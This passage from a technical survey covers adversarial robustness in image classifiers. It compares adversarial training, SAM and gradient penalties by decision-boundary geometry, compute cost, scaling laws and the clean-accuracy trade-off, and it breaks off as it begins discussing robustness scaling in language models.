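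In their comparison on CIFAR-10, it raised AutoAttack accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255 from 84.8% to 86.3% for networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, and clean accuracy from 89.2% to 89.7%. For networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, it raised accuracy under the same ℓ2 test from 79.5% to 80.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.5% to 82.0%.

That comparison used a very small perturbation budget at test time. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the flatness experiments show a gain of 8.5 points at the end of training. The gain falls to one point when both methods use early stopping, and with 1,000 test images a difference that small could easily be chance. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping also does. If the weight perturbations are too small, the network still overfits.

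## What each method does to the decision boundary

Robust accuracy gives the share of images that stay on the correct side of the decision boundary under attack, but it does not describe the boundary's shape. Researchers who have measured the boundary directly find that adversarial training moves it away from images and flattens it. Measurements for implicit methods are much scarcer, and some depend on the network's confidence as well as the boundary's position.

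### How to measure a boundary

The most direct way to estimate the input margin is to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. PGD is unsuitable because it searches for the highest loss among perturbations up to a fixed size, rather than for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary. DeepFool, a common alternative, approximates the network as linear around the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the class changes. It can miss a closer boundary point, so its result is an upper bound on the true distance.

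A cross-section shows the predicted class at every point of a plane through an image. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, point out that the boundary looks far away in most planes spanned by random directions. If the boundary is linear and the image has D values, the distance within a random plane is typically about √(D/2) times the true distance, or 39 times for a CIFAR-10 image. A more informative plane has one axis that points straight at the nearest part of the boundary.

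The spectrum of input curvature is the set of eigenvalues of the input Hessian, 3,072 of them for a CIFAR-10 image. It describes the loss, so multiplying all the scores by ten changes the spectrum without moving the boundary. The boundary has its own curvature in each direction, equal to one divided by the radius of the best-fitting circle, which rescaling the scores does not change.

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure how gradually a network changes its prediction. They draw a straight line from a training image, predicted as class i, to an adversarial example predicted as class j. Boundary thickness is the average length of the part of this line where the probability of i minus the probability of j lies between two chosen values, such as 0 and 0.75. With these values, a two-class linear classifier with weights w has a thickness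 of (ln 7)/‖w‖₂, or about 1.95/‖w‖₂. Doubling w therefore halves the thickness without moving the boundary.

Finally, researchers can look for the smallest perturbation that uses only certain directions. For images, these directions are often frequencies, which range from gradual changes in brightness across the picture to fine detail.

### Before and after adversarial fine-tuning

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues developed their curvature penalty, CURE, after studying how fine-tuning on adversarial examples changes a normally trained network. They fine-tuned one 18-layer residual network on DeepFool examples for 20 passes through CIFAR-10, and another for 10 passes through SVHN. Starting from a trained network isolates the effect of the adversarial examples from other differences between two full training runs.

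In cross-sections, the boundary was flatter and farther from the image after fine-tuning. The input Hessian, averaged over 100 test images, had a few very large eigenvalues before fine-tuning, and these became much smaller afterwards. The table shows the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under four ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
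| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD-7 | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD-20 | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before fine-tuning, PGD-20 lowered accuracy by 38 points more than FGSM did, and afterwards by four points more. FGSM takes a single full-length step in a direction based on the gradient at the clean image. If the loss curves strongly, the gradient changes along the way and the step often ends at a point the network still classifies correctly, so PGD, which keeps recomputing the gradient, does much better. After fine-tuning, the gradient changes little within the budget, so recomputing it gains little. Simple attacks then find the remaining adversarial examples almost as well as complex ones, but far fewer images have one within the budget.

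The input gradient also became more closely aligned with the direction in which the loss curves most. The average cosine between the two directions rose from 0.43 to 0.90, which corresponds to angles of about 65 and 26 degrees. Two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.02.

A nearly linear network would behave this way. If the score is exactly w·x, the logistic loss has a gradient proportional to w and Hessian p(1 − p)wwᵀ, where p is the predicted probability of one class. The loss then curves only along its own gradient, so the cosine is 1. Much of the curvature left after fine-tuning may therefore come from the loss function rather than the network's nonlinearity.

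Fine-tuning with CURE gave a very similar spectrum but lower robust accuracy, so matching the curvature at the images does not guarantee that the boundary will be equally far from them.

A loss that is flat with respect to inputs need not be flat with respect to weights. Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 images and adversarial copies of them. Plots of the loss against the weights looked sharper afterwards, most of all with FGSM copies. The team made only one copy of each image and did not update it as the weights changed. Feng and Paudice trained on fresh perturbations and saw sharpness eventually fall.

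### Distances in many directions

An image could have one short path to the boundary and be far from it in every other direction. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two residual networks of different size and accuracy. For each image, they found the shortest path to the boundary, then the shortest path at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They then measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random mixtures of the directions found so far.

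The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly with each added direction and mostly varied smoothly between directions. In the ordinary network, even the perturbation along the 50th direction was hard to see. Adversarial examples therefore fill large connected regions close to each image. This is evidence against older suggestions that they are isolated points or come from narrow spikes in the boundary.

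After adversarial training, the boundary was farther away, and its distance varied less between directions. Perturbations became visible from about the 20th direction. Paiton and colleagues discarded boundary points that fell outside the valid range of pixel values, which removed up to 60% of the random directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the robust one. The discarded points are probably the more distant ones, so the reported distances may be too short, especially for the ordinary network.

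They also measured the curvature of the boundary, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed the curvature of the loss. At every point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training flattened the boundary more near images than at points between two test images. This agrees with Roth and colleagues, who found that adversarial training regularises mainly near the data. The difference between ordinary and adversarial training was much smaller in random directions, so a study that samples directions at random could easily miss the flattening.

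Adversarial training also changed which classes lie nearby. For eight of the ten classes, the nearby adversarial examples were spread more evenly over the other classes. Entropy, which measures this spread, rose most for deer, from 1.41 to 1.98, but fell for ships, from 1.74 to 1.39. With only ten images per class, the figures for individual classes are uncertain.

### Boundaries and the features in the data

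A network's boundary is close to an image only in some directions. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) argue in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* that these are the directions of features the network uses to tell classes apart. They first trained a ReLU network with ten hidden layers on 100-dimensional inputs. One direction separated the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

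| Directions the perturbation may use | Median distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.5 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 |
| Three random directions | 27.9 |
| Three random noise directions | 102.0 |

After training, the network's output barely depended on the noise. Three random directions gave a shorter distance than three noise directions because random directions overlap slightly with the informative one.

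In real images the informative directions are unknown, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary in separate frequency bands. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close at low frequencies and far at high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances varied less across frequencies. To check whether the architecture caused this pattern, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances moved to the high frequencies, although the new pattern was not an exact mirror image. The data therefore largely determine where the boundary is close.

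Training on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed moved the boundary far from the images in those directions, and lowered accuracy on the original test images by only about three percentage points. A few more passes of training on the filtered images had the same effect on a network already trained on the originals. A network trained only on the originals classified just 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, which shows that it relied on fine detail even though a network can be almost as accurate without it.

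### Small shifts in training points

Adversarial training increased the distance to the decision boundary most in high-frequency directions on all three datasets. This is surprising, because the training perturbations on CIFAR-10 contained almost no high frequencies. On ImageNet, the boundary in those directions was already much farther away than the training perturbations could reach.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use another synthetic dataset to show how a small shift along one direction can change the boundary in another. The training points could be separated in two ways. The classes lay at +ε and −ε along one direction and alternated every 10 units along a second, so a boundary that followed the alternation could stay 5 units from every point. When ε was below 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern. Once ε exceeded 0.5, it abruptly switched to a nearly straight boundary between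 +ε and −ε and stopped using the second direction.

The experiment also shows an implicit bias that reduces robustness. At ε = 1, the straight boundary is at most 1 unit from the training points, whereas the alternating one would have been 5 units away. Both classify every test point correctly, but ordinary training finds the straight boundary, which is simpler and more fragile. Theory predicts the same kind of failure for two-layer ReLU networks on clustered data.

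By analogy, adversarial perturbations could make some features in real images less useful, so that the network stops relying on them and no longer has a boundary in those directions. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 measurements but does not explain why low-frequency perturbations hide high-frequency features in particular.

Training on a few adversarial images can strongly change the decision boundary near them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned an 18-layer residual network on the modified training set. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the directions of the original attacks. It changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

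### Images that the boundary approaches

Adversarial training increases distances overall, but a single update can reduce the distance for many images. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, calculated how fast the boundary moves relative to each image. Let φ be the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong score, and let x̂ be the nearest boundary point, where φ is zero. If an update raises φ at x̂, then x̂ is now on the correct side, and the boundary has moved away from the image by approximately

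(increase in φ at x̂) / ‖∇φ(x̂)‖\*,

where ∇φ is the gradient with respect to the input. For example, if φ rises by 0.01 and the gradient has a dual norm of 5, the distance grows by 0.002, or about half a step on the 256-level scale.

Xu and colleagues applied one step of PGD adversarial training, with a budget of 8/255, to two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with no robustness and one with 42% robust accuracy. They measured how the boundary moved relative to correctly classified images that were within 8/255 of it and in the batch used for the update. It moved towards 28.8% of these images in the non-robust network and 29.4% in the partly robust one. An update follows the average gradient over the batch, and every image shares the same weights, so a change that moves the boundary away from most images can move it towards others.

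These figures give the direction in which the decision boundary was moving at one moment in two networks, so they do not show that it keeps moving closer to the same images throughout training.

Xu and colleagues also designed DyART, which trains on the distances between images and the boundary. It adds a penalty of exp(−αR)/α for each image whose distance R from an approximate boundary is below a cut-off. The penalty's slope is steepest for the closest images, but with the CIFAR-10 settings it is only about 1.2 times as steep at the boundary as at the cut-off of 16/255. In the network without robustness, DyART nearly halved the share of images within 4/255 of the boundary that the boundary approached, from 29.2% to 15.3%.

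The effect on final accuracy was smaller. A wide residual network trained with DyART reached 54.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 53.2% for standard adversarial training and 54.3% for TRADES. Clean accuracy was about 85.6% for both DyART and standard adversarial training, and 82.9% for TRADES. At 16/255, TRADES was slightly more robust than DyART. Conflicting movements within a batch therefore seem to explain only a small part of the remaining robust error.

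### Small score gaps and large distances

Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about distance. They trained 56-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. As the budget grew, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong-class score shrank for most test images. They describe this as samples concentrating around the decision boundary.

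A robust network can have a smaller score gap than an ordinary network and still have a more distant decision boundary. Where the gradient is nearly constant, the distance to the boundary is roughly the score gap divided by the size of that gap's gradient. An ordinary network might have a gap of 10 and a gradient of 20, which puts the boundary 0.5 away. A robust network with a gap of 2 and a gradient of 1 has a boundary 2 away, four times as far.

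On the CIFAR-10 image from the discussion of Lipschitz certificates, the ordinary network gave its top class a far larger lead over the runner-up than the Lipschitz network did, but its decision boundary was much closer to the image.

Other measurements by Wen and colleagues support this explanation. They attacked their networks with a budget of 4/255 and recorded the largest change in the loss for each test image. The average change was 0.134 for the network trained at 4/255, 0.101 for the one trained at 8/255 and 0.089 for the one trained at 16/255. In most layers, the weight matrices also stretched different directions more equally at the largest training budget than at the smallest. Wen and colleagues define distance in the input space separately from the score gap.

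Their observation still helps to explain the loss of clean accuracy. When many score gaps are close to zero, some test images fall just on the wrong side of the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose as the training budget grew, but the average test loss fell because the network made the additional mistakes without much confidence.

### What thickness adds

Boundary thickness depends on the network's confidence as well as on distance, so it is not a reliable measure of distance alone. Yang and colleagues measured it in several kinds of CIFAR-10 network after ordinary training. Weight decay made the boundary thicker, and mixup thickened it more. But the 18-layer residual network trained with mixup had only 2.0% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. Mixup trains the network to change its probabilities gradually between images, which can thicken a boundary that still passes very close to them.

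Yang and colleagues also developed noisy mixup, which blends some images with random noise and adds an extra class for the noise. It thickened the boundary and raised accuracy under the same attack to 11.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.4%.

Thickness was more informative among adversarially trained networks. Yang and colleagues varied the initial learning rate, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on the weights, the amount of cutout and the stopping time when training an 18-layer residual network. Settings that gave a thicker boundary tended to give higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy under attack. The average distance to the boundary, estimated along the direction of an attack, did not distinguish more robust networks from less robust ones. The smallest distance was almost zero in every network because a few images lay next to the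 boundary.

### Measurements for implicit methods

The learning rate affects boundary thickness. In ordinary training, Yang and colleagues found that the boundary became thinner each time they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten. In adversarial training, a larger initial rate gave a thicker boundary. A network usually fits its training images more confidently after the rate is cut, and higher confidence alone makes the boundary thinner, so these results do not show whether the boundary itself moved.

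No published study appears to have measured boundary curvature, thickness or minimum perturbation size for networks trained with SAM. Researchers have mostly studied sharpness and input sensitivity separately, and *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) still describes the two as separate approaches.

Robust accuracy is a rough substitute for measuring distance to the boundary, because it sets an upper limit on the share of test images that are correctly classified and farther from the boundary than the attack's budget. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255 (about 0.13), this limit was about a third of the images under SGD and about half under SAM. SAM therefore probably moves the boundary farther from many images, but about half remain within 0.13 of it. These figures do not show whether the boundary also becomes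 flatter.

The best evidence on architecture comes from Paiton and colleagues, who found that the training method affected the distance to the boundary and its curvature much more than the choice of network or its test accuracy did. But they compared only residual networks, and there seem to be no comparable measurements of curvature for convolutional networks and transformers trained in the same way. Attacks provide only partial evidence for transformers, with results for the ordinarily trained Swin-B implying that essentially every test image lay within one brightness step of the model's boundary.

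## How much robustness each method buys for its cost

The two main drawbacks of making a network robust are extra computation during training and lower accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget or a single attack step often offers a better trade-off than SAM, although SAM and gradient penalties seem to do well on robustness gained per unit of compute. The highest robust accuracies have taken far more compute than one would expect from the number of attack steps.

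### Counting passes through the network

Ordinary training takes two passes per batch, a forward pass to compute the scores and a backward pass to compute gradients. SAM takes four, because it computes the weight gradient at two settings of the weights. Adversarial training with K attack steps takes 2K + 2, because every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, and so does the weight update. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes for the gradient penalty, which has to differentiate a gradient. They also timed three of the methods on a Swin-B transformer.

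| Training | Passes per batch | Relative to ordinary training | Measured time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | 0.75 s |
| SAM | 4 | 2 | – |
| Single-step adversarial training | 4 | 2 | – |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 2.5 | 1.85 s |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | 8 | 4 | 2.94 s |
| PGD-10 adversarial training | 22 | 11 | – |

The measured training times are 2.5 and 3.9 times that of ordinary training, close to the predicted 2.5 and 4. Mehrpanah and colleagues, however, estimate that their gradient penalty takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that ten-step adversarial training takes nine times as much, rather than eleven.

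The lower figure makes sense because an attack step needs no gradients for the weights. Suppose a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, and half of that goes on weight gradients. If a forward pass takes one unit, an attack step takes two and an ordinary training step takes three. Ten attack steps and one update then take 23 units, or 7.7 times as much as an ordinary step. The clean-image term in TRADES, the loss that Bartoldson and colleagues used, brings the total close to nine times.

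### Robustness per unit of compute

One simple way to compare the methods is to divide the gain in robust accuracy by the extra compute, measured in multiples of the compute for ordinary training. The table shows this ratio for the gradient penalty on ImageNet and for the SAM experiments of Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10. All robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack.

| Test | Training | Robust points gained | Extra units | Points per unit | Change in clean accuracy |
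|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Gradient penalty | 51.6 | 1.5 | 34 | −6.4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | PGD-3 | 56.1 | 3 | 19 | −7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 32/255 | SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 20.1 | 1 | 20 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 32/255 | PGD-10 | 53.1 | 10 | 5 | −5.3 |

On this measure, the gradient penalty is nearly twice as good as PGD-3, and SAM is nearly four times as good as PGD-10. But methods that add little compute can score well even if they have little effect. Switching from Adam to SGD raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 18 points for no extra compute, which makes the ratio of gain to added compute infinite. The measure fails in the same way for free adversarial training, which reached 46% under PGD at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 in about the time of ordinary training.

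Returns also diminish. Moving from the gradient penalty to PGD-3 adds 4.5 points for 1.5 units of compute, or three per unit, and moving from SAM to PGD-10 adds 33 points for nine units, or just under four per unit. These later points each take more compute, but a designer who needs them cannot assume that a lighter method will keep adding points at its initial rate. On CIFAR-100, raising SAM's ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 added 4.7 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy from 78.7% to 77.8%.

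The CIFAR-10 comparison is also unfair to adversarial training because Zhang and colleagues tested both networks at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255 but trained the adversarial one at 128/255. The larger training budget lowered its clean accuracy in exchange for robustness to larger perturbations, which the test did not measure.

The trade-off between robustness and clean performance also varies between tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained networks for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and scored the overlap between predicted and true regions out of 100. On the Stanford background dataset, an ℓ∞ PGD attack at 1/255 left a score of 57.3 after ordinary training, 58.7 with SAM and 59.0 with adversarial training at the same budget. Adversarial training lowered the clean score by four points, while SAM raised it slightly, so SAM was clearly the better choice. On VOC2012, another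 segmentation dataset, the same attack left 37.7 after ordinary training and at most 40.4 with SAM. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 64/255 left 56.9, but lowered the clean score from 66.9 to 60.3.

### Adversarial training with a small budget

Single-step adversarial training takes the same four passes as SAM. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained a wide residual network this way on CIFAR-10, using plain FGSM, and tested it with AutoAttack. Clean accuracy was 90.8% and robust accuracy 74.7% at 2/255, falling to 87.9% and 61.6% at 4/255. Zhang and colleagues' 18-layer network with SAM had higher clean accuracy, at 94.7%, but kept only 56.4% at 1/255 under ten-step PGD, a weaker attack with a half or a quarter of the perturbation. The networks differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap in robustness.

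At the larger perturbation budget of 8/255, catastrophic overfitting left plain FGSM training with no robust accuracy. The paper's own variant, which uses a different norm to build the training perturbations, reached 42.4% robust accuracy and 79.8% clean accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the training budget on CIFAR-100. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255 and under Pixle, which rearranges pixels and so falls outside all of the training budgets.

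| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 4.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 69.4% | 56.8% | 4.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 64.3% | 55.7% | 6.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 58.3% | 52.4% | 7.3% |

Training at 1/255 gave almost twice SAM's robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower than SAM's. Raising the training budget to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by another 14 points and also lowered robust accuracy in this test. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 1/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 55/255, already longer than the test perturbations, so there was little to gain from a larger training budget. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9 points.

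SAM remains the better choice when attacks are rare. If a share q of inputs is under attack, overall accuracy is (1 − q) times clean accuracy plus q times robust accuracy. On the CIFAR-100 figures, SAM and adversarial training at 1/255 have equal overall accuracy at q = 17%. SAM was also more accurate under the Pixle attack, although both networks misclassified more than 90% of images.

The same calculation for Swin-B on ImageNet shows that ordinary training is the most accurate choice if less than about 11% of inputs are attacked at 4/255, and PGD-3 is the most accurate above that. The gradient penalty is the most accurate only between 11.1% and 11.3%, so its main advantage is that it takes 37% less computation than PGD-3. These thresholds treat all mistakes as equally harmful. In practice, attackers choose the inputs where a mistake does the most damage, which lowers the threshold at which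 robust training is worthwhile.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from compute, dataset size or parameter count. In 2023 and 2024 two groups fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 wide residual networks. They varied the size of the network, the loss, the activation, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of a million generated images. They then divided the runs into 19 ranges of compute, took the most robust network in each, and fitted

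robust accuracy = C × compute^0.01.

Ten times as much compute raises robust accuracy by only 2.3% in relative terms, for example from 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use and carbon emissions rose about ninefold for the same increase.

Taken literally, the formula implies that going from 60% to 70% would need about five million times as much compute. Other groups had already passed 70%, so the formula describes the recipes that Debenedetti and colleagues tried, not a limit on adversarial training. Their runs also fell short of published results. When they rebuilt one leading recipe from its description and code, they reached 59.9%, compared with the 63.6% originally reported. They could not find the cause, but suggest that such recipes may be sensitive to small changes in set-up. The best predictors of robust accuracy were generated images, the choice of loss and the number of parameters.

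Bartoldson and colleagues gave data a larger role. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using image generators of varying quality. One of their laws has the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is a floor that more of either cannot remove. Better generated images lower both B and E. When the images are good, the cheapest way to improve is to increase N and D at about the same rate. When they are poor, most of any extra compute should go into a larger network.

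According to these laws, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and 70.7% robust accuracy, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and it reached 71.6% robust accuracy. A much larger run, with 500 million training images, reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy.

The attack itself accounts for little of that run's compute. Compared with ordinary training of a 36-million-parameter network for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, the ten-step attack multiplies the compute by nine, the longer training by 50 and the larger network by about ten, for a total factor of roughly 4,500. Single-step training uses twice the compute of ordinary training per batch and already reaches about 42%.

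### Can robust accuracy reach 100%?

Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching that level by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

To find out why robustness might level off, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the perturbed images but could not reliably recognise the original class in 727 of them, or 7% of the whole test set. Some of these images had become ambiguous, while others clearly showed the wrong class. If people correctly classified every image that the network got right, their accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling.

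Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The sample of three people, all from the research team, is very small, and low-resolution CIFAR-10 images are hard to classify even before an attack. Still, the study suggests that part of the remaining error occurs because the 8/255 budget is too large for some images, as Galloway and colleagues had warned.

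### The current records

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 survey by Bunzel. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) achieved this in *MeanSparse* by modifying an already trained network from Bartoldson and colleagues that had scored 73.7%. The table compares recent leaders.

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
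|---|---|---|
| Modified wide residual network, the earlier leader | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Larger wide residual network, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Vision transformer, Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| MeanSparse, Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.3% |

MeanSparse adds a filter before every activation function. The filter uses each channel's mean and standard deviation on the training set. It replaces any value within a chosen number of standard deviations of the mean with the mean itself, and leaves other values unchanged. For example, with a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 0.2 standard deviations, 2.1 becomes 2 and 2.5 stays the same. Small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can add many of them together.

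The filter needs no further training and adds almost no computation, and it raised the ImageNet record at 4/255 from 59.6% to 62.1% and the CIFAR-100 record at 8/255 from 42.7% to 44.8%. But its output is constant near the mean, so gradients there are zero. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack is usually weaker than the others, so some of the roughly two-point improvement could come from gradient masking.

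The vision transformer comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). It is arguably a better network than MeanSparse, because it is only 0.3 points less robust and is two points more accurate on clean images. It took a lot of compute to train. Robust accuracy was 72.2% after 2,000 passes through the data, and training five times as long added 2.8 points. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, the full run would take nearly two days on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

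The leading networks all use adversarial training with images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still call this the leading method, and they improve it by training the classifier's internal features to match those of the diffusion model. A linear classifier using only the diffusion model's own features resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network did. Like SAM, these features gave some robustness without any attacks in training, but they fell well behind adversarial training against larger perturbations.

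### How much clean accuracy robustness costs

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not the accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training. Bunzel collected this baseline for 184 of the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. For about half of them, no one had published a baseline for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used one from a related architecture. The table shows the mean loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, first for all 184 networks and then for exact matches only.

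| Benchmark | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The figure of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel reports that the MeanSparse network's clean accuracy of 75.13% is 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. *VanillaBench* uses exactly that value for the same substitute architecture on CIFAR-10, while ordinary wide residual networks reach only about 81% on CIFAR-100. The baseline therefore seems to have come from CIFAR-10. The figure of 14.0 points from exact matches is more trustworthy, although it is based on only ten networks.

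Other choices make the losses look smaller than they are. Some of the ImageNet baselines were trained with older recipes, which give lower ordinary accuracy than newer ones. About a quarter of the robust networks in the two CIFAR ℓ∞ benchmarks used extra training data. The Swin-B experiment avoids most of these problems because every network started from the same weights. In that experiment, PGD-3 training lowered ordinary accuracy by seven points.

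Bunzel also compares robust networks with the best ordinary network of any design, which gives mean accuracy losses of 7.7 to 29.5 points. These figures measure how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust network over the best available alternative, but they combine the effect of adversarial training with the effects of differences in architecture, size and data.

The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of new robust networks on ImageNet rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust networks in the ℓ∞ benchmark have an average clean accuracy of 93.7%, six points above the average for all 98 networks. The most robust networks are also among the most accurate, although each would probably be more accurate without adversarial training.

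### Is the trade-off inherent?

Researchers disagree about whether some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues proved that it is unavoidable in their data model, which has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many weak features that an attacker can make look exactly like the other class's.

Some inputs have a strong feature that points to the positive class and weak features that point to the negative one. On clean data, 5% of negative examples look like this, so a classifier with 1% error on each class can label at most a fifth of them positive. Under attack, 95% of positive examples look exactly like these negative ones, so the classifier labels at most a fifth of those correctly. Its robust accuracy is therefore no more than about 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean error is e, robust accuracy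 is at most e·p/(1 − p), regardless of the amount of data or compute.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on real image datasets. They measured the distance between images of different classes in several standard datasets and found that it was typically more than twice the usual perturbation budget, ε. If the classes are at least 2ε apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible example is correct on every clean input and on every perturbation smaller than ε. The score of such a classifier is also smooth. On this view, current methods lower clean accuracy because they do not make networks smooth enough near the data, or because the networks generalise poorly.

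The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data, but distances between sampled images cannot show which assumption is right. Among 50,000 random examples from the model of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, even the closest two with opposite labels would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature. An attacker needs to change each feature by only 0.06, so the samples look extremely well separated, yet the trade-off is unavoidable. Whether a trade-off exists depends on whether the full classes are separated, including images that are not in the dataset.

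A shortage of data seems to cause much of the current loss in accuracy. When Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images alone, it reached 77.2% accuracy on clean images and 56.9% under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the training images came from a diffusion model, clean accuracy was 94.4% and accuracy under the same attack was 73.8%. Both rose by about 17 points, so the network trained on CIFAR-10 alone had not reached an unavoidable trade-off between them.

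With that much data, raising the TRADES coefficient β also stopped trading clean accuracy for robustness. Increasing β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy slightly, from 71.2% to 70.7%. In the original TRADES experiments, robust accuracy rose with β.

These results do not show that the loss would disappear with unlimited data. The images that became unrecognisable in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest a conflict that more data cannot remove. The team found early signs that attacks during training also produce such images, so some adversarial training may teach the network false labels. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. One way would be to use a smaller budget, or one that adapts to each image.

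### Scale and adversarial training in language models

Evidence from language models also suggests that size alone is an unreliable defence. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as recognising spam or judging whether a film review is positive. The attacks added a short string of text to each input, usually at the end.

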